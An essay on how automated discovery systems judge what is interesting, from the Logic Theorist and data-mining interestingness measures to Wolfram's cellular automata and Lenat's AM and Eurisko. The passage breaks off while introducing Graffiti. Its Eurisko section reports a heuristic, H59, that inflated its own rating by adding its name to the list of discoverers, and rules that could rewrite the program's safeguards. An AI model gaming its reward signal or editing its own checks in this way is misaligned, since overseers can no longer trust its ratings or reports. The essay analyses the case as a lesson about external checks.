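# Caring, intelligence and how a discoverer decides what is interesting

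## The question, and four things caring can mean

Interestingness is the degree to which a rule, conjecture or theorem deserves attention or further work. The word is a technical term in data mining and automated mathematics, where computer searches find far more true statements than anyone could read, so there has to be some way to choose which to keep. Mathematicians make the same kind of choice all the time, mostly without a formula. People disagree about whether a system could choose well without caring about anything, partly because they use "caring" to mean at least four different things.

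The problem of selection is as old as automated reasoning. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. As a baseline they considered the "British Museum algorithm", which uses no judgment. It starts with a list of the axioms, applies the rules of inference in every possible way, adds the results to the list, and repeats. Given unlimited time, it reaches every theorem of the system. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that hardly anything on the resulting list would pass for mathematics.

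The rule of substitution alone shows why. It allows any expression to replace a variable, provided that it replaces the variable throughout. One axiom of the logic is "(p or p) implies p". Replacing p with "p or q" gives "([p or q] or [p or q]) implies (p or q)". This is true and was not on the list before, but a reader learns nothing from it. The machine can then substitute something for q, and so on forever.

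In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram listed theorems of basic logic in order of increasing complexity and highlighted the 14 that typical textbooks name. The last two of these are the distributive laws, at positions 2813 and 2814, so about 2,800 unnamed theorems come before them.

But with one exception (the second distributive law), the 14 theorems are exactly those that don't follow from simpler ones earlier in the list. Wolfram sees each of these as a simplest statement of something new. A machine could apply this criterion, and the results closely match the textbooks, but eventually no more theorems meet it. When he applied it to a version of logic built from the single connective Nand ("not both"), the last theorem he highlighted was 539th in the list. By then the highlighted theorems formed a complete axiom system, from which all the rest of logic follows, so no later theorem could qualify.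 Wolfram therefore suggests that a theorem might also count as interesting if only a long proof connects it to simpler ones, which would include the second distributive law.

Nobody can write out the list for mathematics as a whole. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) model how definitions shorten long deductions. They argue that the amount of mathematics people value grows only polynomially with length, while the number of valid deductions grows exponentially. If they are right, the share worth having shrinks towards zero as a search goes deeper. They rely on toy models that fit the data from one library, so their work is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact rate.

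### Generating and selecting

In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey of five discovery programs, Colton, Bundy and Walsh call a statement a conjecture while its truth is in dispute, and a theorem once someone has produced a proof, which they define as an argument for it that stands unrefuted. They mention Fermat's last theorem as a famous exception, since it had that name for over 350 years without a correct proof. Here, *candidate* means any rule, concept, conjecture or theorem that a search has produced and that nobody has yet judged worth keeping.

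A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. A person, or nowadays often an AI system, writes the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, and the program's core accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. Lean is one such assistant, and its users collaboratively write Mathlib, its main library of machine-checked mathematics. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, counted 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in Mathlib on 2 February 2026, with 8.4 million links between declarations and the ones they rely on. Checking establishes whether a theorem holds, but it doesn't distinguish a landmark theorem from the statement about p and q above, which Lean would accept just as readily.

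Discovery, then, consists of generating candidates and selecting among them. Henri Poincaré thought that creating consists precisely in not making useless combinations. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) showed how much selection matters, even with a fixed goal, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic of symbolic logic. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive procedure they devised for comparison would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

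The theorems the program had in memory also mattered. With all the earlier theorems stored, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it found no proof. When the experimenters added back one helpful theorem, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. So the choice of which results to keep affects what a searcher can find next, whether or not anyone wants to read those results.

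However, Whitehead and Russell had picked those 52 theorems. The Logic Theorist selected steps towards a target that people gave it, which is different from selecting the target. When the target is fixed, exhaustive search can in principle replace judgment, because the British Museum algorithm eventually reaches the target and a simple comparison identifies it. Without a target, more time doesn't help, because the algorithm has no way to tell which of the theorems it lists are interesting.

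Selection can begin before all the candidates have been generated. Colton and colleagues found that a program can use a measure of interest to prune its output, to steer its search towards promising regions, or to restrict the search space so that dull candidates never come up. The program usually has to judge a candidate at once, though the worth of a mathematical idea may become clear only much later. Gangloff adds that selection is becoming the bottleneck, because AI systems now generate conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them.

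### What interestingness is not

Truth can't replace interestingness, even though it is easier to measure. People find the Goldbach conjecture interesting although nobody knows whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Aksenov and colleagues note that the conjecture could even be true and have no proof. People can also stay interested in a conjecture after it is refuted. Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in 2026, by Gangloff's account, and several mathematicians then put effort into checking and digesting the counterexample.

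Novelty isn't a reliable guide to value either. Probably nobody had ever written down that 48,271 + 90,356 = 138,627, and nobody needed to. Gangloff gives the opposite example of a reformulation that isn't novel, since it adds no new fact, but is very valuable because it shortens many proofs.

The difficulty of establishing a result also doesn't determine how interesting it is. A statement of the millionth decimal digit of π is short and takes a long calculation to establish, but it is not a good theorem. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is interesting even though its proof takes only a few lines.

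Usefulness is the most plausible substitute, since mathematicians value results that help to prove others. One can count such uses in Mathlib. Li and colleagues found that its second most cited declaration, with 69,580 citations, is Eq.refl, which states that a thing is equal to itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic result about finding a number with prescribed remainders, is not in the top 100. The count partly reflects how the software works, because Lean inserts 74.2% of all the links automatically, but a mathematician proving things by hand also relies on "a thing is equal to itself" far more often than on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Interestingness also depends on who is judging, since a physicist may value a theorem for what it lets her compute and a pure mathematician may value the same theorem for its place in a theory.

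### Four claims that sound alike

"Intelligence requires caring" can mean any of the following, from weak to strong.

- Intelligence requires a *selection criterion*: some procedure that ranks candidates, wherever it came from.
- Intelligence requires *motivation*, a standing preference that makes a system start, direct and keep up its own efforts.
- Intelligence requires *stakes*. The system itself must be able to lose or gain something, such as its continued existence, and its preferences must depend on that.
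- Intelligence requires *felt concern*, the conscious feeling that something matters.

A selection criterion can be very thin. Gangloff describes a theorem x by a row of measurements φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on (the length of its statement, the depth of the results under its proof), and describes whoever judges it by a row of weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The interest of the theorem for that judge is the weighted sum

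I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Suppose that a judge gives depth a weight of 2 and statement length a weight of −1. A theorem that scores 0.9 for depth and 0.3 for length would get 1.5. Another, with 0.4 and 0.1, would get 0.7 and rank lower. Gangloff writes that each weight expresses how much the judge "cares" about that aspect. This is a good use of the word, but caring in this sense requires only simple arithmetic.

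A chess program can rank candidate moves but lacks motivation. It scores the positions it could reach and plays the move that leads to the best one. But it does not start a game, look for a stronger opponent or review a defeat unless a person or another program prompts it to.

One could object that, within a game, the program pursues checkmate stubbornly enough, and that its opponent does well to think of it as wanting the queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of thinking the intentional stance. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, we predict what an organism will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals and relevant beliefs, and the stance sometimes extends even to a thermostat. The thermostat is a harder case for the definitions above than the chess program. It has a standing target and switches on the heating unprompted all winter, which on a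 generous reading is a minimal kind of motivation. But it has no stakes, since it loses nothing if the house freezes, and a turn of the dial replaces its target. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does have something to lose, though few people would credit it with feelings about that.

A simple system can therefore meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The argument is about systems able to do research, and the same may not be true of them. "Intelligence" also needs a definition, because a system might solve any problem people set for it with a bare selection criterion and still need something more to choose good problems for itself.

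### What would count as evidence

The evidence for the claim about a selection criterion comes from running programs. One can compare a search that ranks its candidates with one that does not, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did, or compare a formula's ranking with the choices of people who know the field.

Such experiments don't test motivation, because the experimenter supplies it by starting the run. Animals and people with brain damage are more informative. An animal that keeps exploring without a food reward has a drive to explore for its own sake. If a patient had lost the drive to begin anything but could still reason through a problem a doctor gave her, then solving assigned problems would not depend on motivation, though finding problems still might. When an AI system produces a new theorem, it also helps to look at who chose the question. Intentional-stance descriptions, which explain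 a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, settle little here because they can be applied even to a thermostat.

Stakes are harder to test. A clean experiment would compare two systems that differ only in whether they can lose something, and it is not obvious how to build such a pair. Most of the case for stakes is philosophical, like John Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* connects that remark with computers having no sense of a self that experience could diminish.

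A further problem with felt concern is that there is no agreed test for feeling. Mathematicians can report what they feel when they recognise a good idea. These reports are evidence that feeling accompanies the judgment in people, but they cannot show that the judgment would fail without the feeling.

### Whose criterion is it?

A second distinction applies to all four claims. A *derived criterion* takes its content from someone else's choices or instructions. The weights in Gangloff's formula are derived because he fits them to theorems that mathematicians have already singled out. AM, a discovery program of the 1970s, is a less obvious case. Its user could interrupt a run and name a concept, which the program treated as a sign of interest. Colton and colleagues report that 33 of AM's 43 heuristics for judging concepts passed on interest from elsewhere, so a little attention from the user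 influenced much of what the program did next.

A criterion would be a system's own if its content came from the system's history or needs. An agent that prefers problems on which it has recently been improving comes closer to this, since its preferences depend on what it has learned so far. But a programmer still decided that it should prefer improvement.

That complication also applies to people. Graduate students pick up much of their taste from supervisors and the canon they study, and Gangloff concedes that when trained mathematicians agree on what is interesting, they may only be agreeing on what they have learned to value together. If a criterion that came from outside always remained derived, hardly any mathematician would have one of her own. One might instead ask whether the student can later reject what her supervisor admired and keep working by her new judgment.

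## Ranking automatically generated rules by formula

The simplest selection criteria are formulas that a program computes from data, with no information about what anyone wants. Freitas (2006), in *Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?*, counted more than 50 such formulas, which data miners call interestingness measures. They rank rules that a program has extracted from a database. The simplest kind of rule is the association rule, "people who buy X also buy Y", where X and Y are sets of products with no product in common.

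Even a small shop has too many possible rules. Each product can go on the left, go on the right, or stay out of the rule, so d products allow 3^d arrangements. A rule needs at least one product on each side, but 2^d arrangements have an empty left side and 2^d have an empty right side. Subtracting both removes the completely empty arrangement twice, so we add it back once, which leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 rules. That makes 602 rules for 6 products, 57,002 for 10, and about 5 × 10^47 for 100.

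### Support, confidence and lift

The two classic measures are support and confidence. The *support* of a rule is the share of all baskets that contain both X and Y. Its *confidence* is the share of the baskets containing X that also contain Y. A user sets a minimum for each, and the program returns every rule that reaches both. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* tries this on five baskets and six products, where minimums of 20% support and 50% confidence eliminate more than 80% of the 602 possible rules.

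Support lets a program skip much of the search. If few baskets contain beer and bread, no more than that can contain beer, bread and milk, so the program can ignore every larger set that includes beer and bread. With a minimum of three baskets out of five, this cuts the number of sets of up to three products to consider from 41 to 13. But the minimum also throws out rules about things that people seldom buy, before the program has checked how strong those rules are. Such rules may still be useful, since a jeweller, for example, might learn more from a pattern in ten sales than a grocer learns from a pattern in a thousand sales.

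Confidence can also mislead because it ignores how common the second item is overall. Suppose that out of 1,000 baskets, 200 contain tea, 800 contain coffee and 150 contain both. The rule "tea implies coffee" has a support of 15% and a confidence of 150/200, or 75%, but 80% of all baskets contain coffee. Tea buyers are therefore slightly less likely than average to buy coffee, and a manager would be wrong to take the rule as a sign that the two sell well together.

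*Lift* corrects for this by dividing the confidence by the overall share of baskets with Y. A lift of 1 means X makes no difference, and a lift above 1 means Y is more common where X is present. For tea and coffee it is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. *Association Analysis* also gives an example with tea and honey, in which only half of the tea drinkers use honey. A minimum confidence of 70% would exclude the rule linking tea to honey. But only 12% of people overall use honey, so the lift is 0.50/0.12, or about 4.17.

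### Why the formulas disagree

Lift also has problems. *Association Analysis* applies nine measures to ten pairs of items, each with 10,000 records, and some of the measures rank the pairs very differently. Two of the pairs show why. The correlation in the last line of the table ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both items | 8,123 | 61 |
| First item only | 83 | 2,483 |
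| Second item only | 424 | 4 |
| Neither | 1,370 | 7,452 |
| Lift | 1.16 | 3.69 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Pair 1 is the most interesting of the ten by correlation but only sixth by lift, while pair 2 is the least interesting by correlation and first by lift. Pair 1's lift can't exceed 1.17 because its second item already appears in about 85% of the records, and that share can't rise above 100%. Pair 2 can have a much higher lift because its second item is rare.

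Both rankings are reasonable. If these were shopping baskets, pair 2 would concern 61 sales, and a manager could reasonably ignore it. But suppose the first item is contact with a chemical and the second is a disease. Then 61 of the 65 patients had contact with the chemical, and people exposed to it fell ill about 45 times as often as people who weren't. An epidemiologist would want to investigate at once. The counts are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the counts must give the pair the same score in both.

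One can still work out which formula suits which job by checking how it behaves when the data change in ways that shouldn't matter. Suppose the shop selling tea and coffee merges its records with those of a hardware store, which adds 1,000 baskets containing neither. The habits of tea buyers haven't changed, but the lift of "tea implies coffee" doubles from 0.94 to 1.88, because coffee is now in only 40% of all baskets. The cosine (the number of baskets with both items, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' totals) is unaffected by baskets that contain neither, so it stays at 0.375. Someone studying which words occur together in documents would also need a measure with this property, since adding articles about ice fishing shouldn't strengthen the link between "data" and "mining".

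Medical researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to recruit, so they need a measure whose value doesn't depend on those proportions. Of the nine measures, only the odds ratio meets this requirement. It is the "both" count times the "neither" count, divided by the product of the other two counts. But the odds ratio is sensitive to the number of records that contain neither item, so it would be a poor choice for the documents.

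Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, compared 21 measures and concluded that each suits some applications and not others. They also found that many of the measures agree once one removes the rules with low support or rescales the tables so that the items are equally common. For the remaining cases, they proposed having an expert rank a small set of tables by hand and adopting the measure whose ranking is closest to the expert's, so the choice of formula depends on a person's judgment.

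### Surprise and usefulness

Changing the formula doesn't help with rules that are always correct but obvious. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, give the classic example of "if the patient is pregnant, then the patient is female". Everyone already knows this rule, but its confidence is 100%, and in a hospital where half the patients are women its lift is 2, the highest that any rule predicting "female" could reach there.

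Real databases are full of such rules. Freitas describes a search of census data that produced "five year olds don't work" and "men don't give birth". He also describes a medical search that produced 29,050 rules, of which the user considered only 220, less than 1%, interesting or unexpected. A rule also doesn't need high accuracy to be interesting. In another medical project, senior doctors found rules with a confidence of only 40–60% novel, and more accurate than what some junior doctors knew.

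The formulas so far are *objective* measures, which depend only on the rule and the data. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, argued that one also needs *subjective* measures, which depend on who is looking. They said a pattern might interest someone because it is unexpected, meaning that it conflicts with what the person believes, or because it is actionable, meaning that the person can use it to their advantage.

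A pattern can be unexpected or actionable without being both. Suppose the head of a university department plans to nominate Professor Y, who always gets good student ratings, for a teaching award. Another good set of ratings is expected, but it is actionable because the nomination can now go ahead. If only 8% of the students on a course return their evaluation forms, when 60–90% normally do, that is unexpected but not actionable for the head of department, who has no control over whether students fill in forms. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin believed that most patterns with one property also have the other, but they offered no data.

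They then turned unexpectedness into a formula. Some beliefs are *hard*, and no evidence will change them. If a report lists more responses than there are students on the course, the reader concludes that the data are wrong, and any pattern of this kind counts as interesting. Other beliefs are *soft*, and each has a probability. The interest of a pattern is the amount by which it changes these probabilities, relative to where they started, added up over all the soft beliefs:

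I = sum over beliefs of |new probability − old probability| / old probability

Suppose the head of department is 85% sure that instructors generally get higher ratings than their courses, and a new report supports this belief. If such a report has a 62% chance of appearing when the belief is true and a 42% chance when it is false, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.85 × 0.62 / (0.85 × 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.42), or about 0.89, and the report's interest is about 0.05. For the opposite report, the two chances are swapped, so the probability falls to about 0.79 and the interest is about 0.07. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proved that, when the chances are symmetric in this way, a pattern that contradicts a belief is always at least as interesting as one that confirms it, if the person thought the belief more likely true than false.

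This filters out the pregnancy rule, because it won't change anyone's belief that pregnant patients are female. But someone has to write down the beliefs first, which takes a lot of time. Every belief on the list counts equally, so a pattern that shifts a belief about parking scores as high as one that shifts a belief about teaching by the same proportion. Whoever makes the list therefore decides what matters, for example by leaving out parking. Later work also tried to account for the reader's effort. According to *Cube Interestingness* (2022), the data-mining researcher De Bie looks for patterns that improve the user's beliefs the most while putting the least strain on the user's resources.

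Actionability refers to purposes even more directly. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin describe KEFIR, a system that searched health insurance claims for important changes in cost, usage or quality. Experts specified what to do about each type of finding and how likely that was to work, and KEFIR measured how interesting a finding was by how much money the action could save. This ranking makes sense only because the people paying for healthcare wanted to save money. KEFIR's criterion was derived, since its content came from those people and their experts, and KEFIR could rank findings without any motivation or stakes of its own.

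### Testing the formulas against experts

Until the early 2000s, hardly anyone checked whether the objective measures matched what people found interesting. In *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004) compared 39 of these measures with one medical expert's judgments. A program extracted rules from hepatitis patients' records, and the expert labelled each rule as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting. He did this in two rounds, putting twelve rules in the top two categories in the first and eight in the second.

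Ohsaki and colleagues then ranked the same rules with each formula and assigned the same number of each label, starting from the top. They scored each formula mainly on how many of the expert's interesting rules it identified and how many labels it got right overall. Six formulas did well in both rounds and beat random selection. One was recall, the share of cases with the predicted outcome that also meet the rule's condition. Prevalence, which is how common the outcome is, did worst in both rounds.

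The formulas still agreed only modestly with the expert. Freitas points out that the best correlation between any formula and the expert's labels was 0.48 in both rounds, and that only one formula reached 0.4 in the first round and four in the second.

Credibility, a formula that combines probabilities with the number of cases behind a rule, also rose from 34th place in the first round to first in the second, although the disease and the expert were the same. With so few interesting rules, this may be chance. But in the first round, a few rules had given the expert the idea that the level of GPT, a liver enzyme that doctors measure in hepatitis patients, might rise and fall in three-year cycles, contrary to medical common sense. In the second round he had this hypothesis to confirm, so different rules may have interested him. Ohsaki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

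Because a single expert can't show whether a formula works for people in general, Carvalho and colleagues used eight data sets, including census records, intensive care patients and university entrance exams, with one expert user for each. They extracted between 232 and 20,253 rules per data set and ranked them by 11 measures. Each user saw nine rules: three from the top of the average ranking, three from the middle and three from the bottom. The user scored each rule 1 if it was already known, 2 if it added a little and 3 if it was truly new.

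Carvalho and colleagues counted a correlation of at least 0.6 in the right direction as strong, and 31 of the 88 combinations of measure and data set (35.2%) met that standard. Most of these came from three data sets, all about students, on which the large majority of the measures had strong correlations. On each of the other five data sets, only one measure did, and it was usually a different one.

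Even 35% is probably too high. With nine rules, a correlation of 0.6 is below the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.67. Two of the perfect correlations came from a measure that gave a value for only two of the nine rules, and any two points lie on a straight line. On the other hand, users rated how new each rule was to them, and none of the formulas used any information about what the users already knew. Freitas summarises a follow-up with 45 users, which found considerably weaker correlations overall.

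One of the 11 measures, attribute surprisingness, was an attempt to build surprise into an objective formula. It favours rules that use attributes that are usually poor predictors of the outcome, on the theory that users already know about the informative ones. It came last, and on the census data for the city of Curitiba, the rules it ranked highest tended to be the ones the user already knew.

Looking for exceptions is more promising. In Freitas's example of car accident data, people wearing seat belts generally escaped injury, but children wearing seat belts did not. People tend to know the general rule but not the exception. Reversals, known as Simpson's paradox, also surprise most people. In an example from *Association Analysis*, 55% of customers who buy a high-definition television also buy an exercise machine, compared with 45% of other customers. But among students the figures are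 10% and 11.8%, and among working adults 57.7% and 58.1%, so in both groups television buyers are slightly less likely to buy the machine. The overall figures show the opposite because working adults buy more of both. However, Freitas notes that most papers proposing such methods never showed the results to users.

Another option is to learn from the user how to combine the formulas. In one experiment that Freitas reviews, a program used the values of 39 measures to predict an expert's labels, and the best version got 81.6% right. He doesn't give the score for always guessing the most common label, so it is hard to know how good that is. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) takes the same approach, learning a user's ranking from seven measures, each from a different group of measures that behave alike. Its experiments use simulated users, so they can show that the method recovers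 a ranking generated by some procedure, but not that it matches a person's interest. *DiSARM* (2026) instead uses language models, which can supply some of the background knowledge that users once had to write down.

### Choosing among 256 simple programs

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, whose list of logic theorems came up earlier, studied rules that, unlike association rules, don't describe anything people do. They are the rules for cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. A computer can run them all in moments, and none of them is true or false, so the only thing left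 to decide is which ones deserve attention.

Wolfram decided which rules were interesting largely by looking at the pictures they produce when each step is printed below the last. Starting from a single black cell, rule 254 gives a solid triangle, rule 250 a chequerboard and rule 90 a pattern of triangles within triangles. Rule 30 is just as short, yet much of its picture looks random. Under this rule, a cell copies its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour. Under rule 110, a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if its right neighbour is black. This produces small structures that travel across a regular background and collide in complicated ways.

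A formula could have made part of this selection. Ordinary compression software shrinks the picture of rule 250, a chequerboard, to almost nothing, and shrinks the picture of rule 30 much less. But a picture of coin tosses is even harder to compress, so a program that ranked pictures by how hard they are to compress would put noise at the top. Someone would have to specify how much order to look for if the program were to favour rule 110 over both the chequerboard and the noise.

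Wolfram himself thinks purposes are hard to avoid here. He argues that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other, including those in a human brain. If so, the sophistication of a computation can't be what makes it intelligent or interesting, because turbulent air would qualify too. He thinks some computations stand out because of their connection to human purposes and history. Rule 30 fits this account quite well, since his company's software, Mathematica, used it to generate random numbers, which people want for many purposes.

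However, some properties of these rules don't depend on anyone's purposes. A system is *universal* if, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal and published the proof in 2004. He showed how to arrange the moving structures so that their collisions carry out the steps of another system already known to be universal. His construction needs a starting row that repeats forever in both directions. One can debate whether the definition should allow this, but that is a technical question whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants to use the rule for.

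This shows that a criterion can be free of purposes, but not that the choice of criterion is. Universality is only one of endless precisely definable properties. Having a prime number as a label is another, but nobody singles out rules 2, 3 and 5 for that. Universality also can't explain the attention to rule 30, which Wolfram singled out without a proof that it was universal. A defender of universality can answer that it matters beyond human projects. If a system is universal, no general method can settle every question about what it will eventually do, which limits anyone who tries to predict it, whatever their reasons. The choice of criterion would then still depend on a purpose, but only the wish to predict, which any inquirer is likely to have.

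## Early mathematical discovery programs and their hand-written heuristics

A program that mines a shop's records works with a given set of products, but a mathematical discovery program also invents the concepts it makes conjectures about, so it can do useless work in even more ways. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, programmers tried to prevent this by writing *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote two of the best-known programs of this kind, AM and Eurisko. He called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and AM's heuristics were his own hindsight about how mathematics tends to develop.

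### AM's route from sets to prime numbers

Lenat finished AM, his doctoral project, in 1976. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, describes AM as a program that defines new mathematical objects and operations, gathers data about them and makes conjectures that connect them, but can't prove anything.

AM began with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets. It stored each concept as a form with 25 slots for things like a definition, examples, related concepts and conjectures. Most of a new concept's slots were empty. Filling or checking a slot was a *task*, and AM kept its tasks on an agenda, a list ordered by numerical worth that could grow to 4,000 entries.

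AM repeatedly took the task at the top of its agenda, such as "find examples of sets whose members are all sets", and looked for heuristics that applied to it. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, counts 243 heuristics, while Colton and colleagues count 242. Some heuristics filled in the slot, some defined a new concept, and some proposed further tasks. A heuristic that proposed a task also supplied reasons for it, with a number for each. AM's formula considered the number of reasons and how strongly they favoured the concept, the slot and the action, with most weight on the concept. The result set the task's place on the agenda, and AM moved on to the task now at the top.

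Other heuristics rated the concepts themselves. A concept was dull if several attempts had produced few examples, and more interesting if more than one route led to it. A combination of two operations was interesting if it had an interesting property that neither operation had alone. For instance, doubling a whole number and then adding one always gives an odd number, which neither operation does alone.

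AM got from sets to prime numbers by way of *bags*, which are collections that can contain the same item more than once. A bag of five identical marks can stand for the number 5, and combining two bags adds their numbers. Repeated addition gives multiplication. One of AM's general techniques was to invert an operation, and inverting multiplication gives all the ways to write a number as a product. AM could then count the number's divisors. The primes are the numbers with exactly two. AM also arrived at the opposite extreme, the highly composite numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number.

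AM went on to make some famous conjectures, including Goldbach's and the statement that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. When a conjecture failed on the data, AM sometimes repaired it, for example by changing "all primes are odd" to "all primes except 2 are odd".

This is an impressive list for a program that started from sets, but Lenat's preferences influenced it. AM could invent only about 170 concepts in a run, so it could not follow many unproductive leads, and the concepts the user named as interesting mattered more as a result. Colton and colleagues point out that any interest Lenat showed in division greatly increased the chance that AM would reach the number of divisors and then the primes. Lenat himself wrote that the best examples of AM at work were "brought to full fruition only by a human developer".

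In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of both AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's description of them. The second criticism is more serious for anyone who wants to learn from AM, because if the heuristics in the write-up don't match what the code did, a reader can't tell whether general rules or something more specific led to the primes. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich counted AM as a success because it did interesting and novel things, but as a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded. Researchers could, for example, have switched off the heuristics that rated concepts, let AM choose its tasks at random, and checked whether it still reached the primes.

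### Why AM seemed to work, and why it stopped

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown recall the original explanation that AM drew its power from its large body of heuristics, and that it stopped producing new ideas because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. For example, heuristics about sets are of limited help with prime numbers.

By 1983 Lenat had a less flattering explanation, which involved Lisp, the programming language he used. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a "set of sets" checked that the thing was a set and that all its members were sets. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout, which gave a working test for a list of lists. AM treated the new code as the definition of a worthwhile concept, and it often was.

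AM was really exploring short Lisp programs. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts take only a line or two of Lisp, and a small change to one of them often produces another. This would not happen in most languages or most subjects, and Lenat concluded that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful, so AM stopped making discoveries.

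If Lenat was right, much of AM's selection took place before its heuristics rated any candidates. The language made good candidates common, and even mediocre heuristics do well when a large share of the candidates are good. AM is therefore weak evidence that 243 rules of thumb can capture what makes a concept interesting. Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

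### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its heuristics as well. In AM's successor, Eurisko, each heuristic was a concept with its own slots, so a heuristic could examine, rate and rewrite other heuristics or itself. This failed badly at first because the heuristics were long pieces of code, sometimes over a page, and small changes almost always ruined them. Lenat then split each heuristic across dozens of slots with a few lines of code in each, and the changes began to produce useful rules.

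Ratings in Eurisko ran from 0 to 1,000 and changed with experience. One subject it worked on was a war game with spaceships, and its entry for the "energy gun" had two ratings. The first, for how useful the guns were on a ship, fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles because ships could buy enough armour to be immune to them. The second, for how useful the entry was to Eurisko's own research, fell from 500 to 400 after some time spent comparing energy guns with other weapons produced nothing useful.

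Eurisko kept the same kind of records on its heuristics. One of its rules was that anything often successful is worth trying to generalise. Eurisko applied this rule to a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version passed its first, quick test of relevance much more often than the original, but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It kept only one of them unchanged, which was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

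Then a new heuristic, H59, rose to a rating of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko was supposed to reward rules for their discoveries, but it assigned credit by reading a list of names that the rules could edit. A rule could therefore gain worth by adding its name to the list, without discovering anything. Because Eurisko relied more on rules with high worth, it favoured such a rule as soon as one appeared, and the rating no longer measured how good the rule was. None of this required H59 to want a high rating.

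Lenat found this kind of problem hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. He also describes a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That rule happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

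Eurisko's ratings came partly from its own history, so they were closer than AM's fixed rules to a criterion of its own. But the H59 episode shows that a criterion doesn't get better just because the system can change it. Something has to check the changes, and that check fails if the system can rewrite it too. In Eurisko, the protected code did some of this checking and Lenat did the rest. During the war-game project, he reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

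The war game also had a check entirely outside the program. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat entered Eurisko's fleets in a national tournament, and they won both times. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Many of the winning designs exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Unlike H59, the ships did meet the criterion for success, though in a way the game's designers hadn't intended. Lenat didn't mind, since he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare.

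Eurisko did less well in mathematics, where there was no tournament. It started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. But Lenat reports that it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, perhaps because so many mathematicians had already explored those fields.

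### Graffiti's test for saying something new

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz described in 1988, contributed far more to mathematics than AM did, though it had far fewer rules. It works mainly on graphs, which are sets of points (*nodes*) with lines (*edges*) joining some of them. Mathematicians attach many numbers to a graph, such as its *chromatic number*, the fewest colours needed to colour its nodes so that no two joined nodes match. Graffiti takes a list of such numbers and conjectures that one of them, or a sum of several, is never larger than another.

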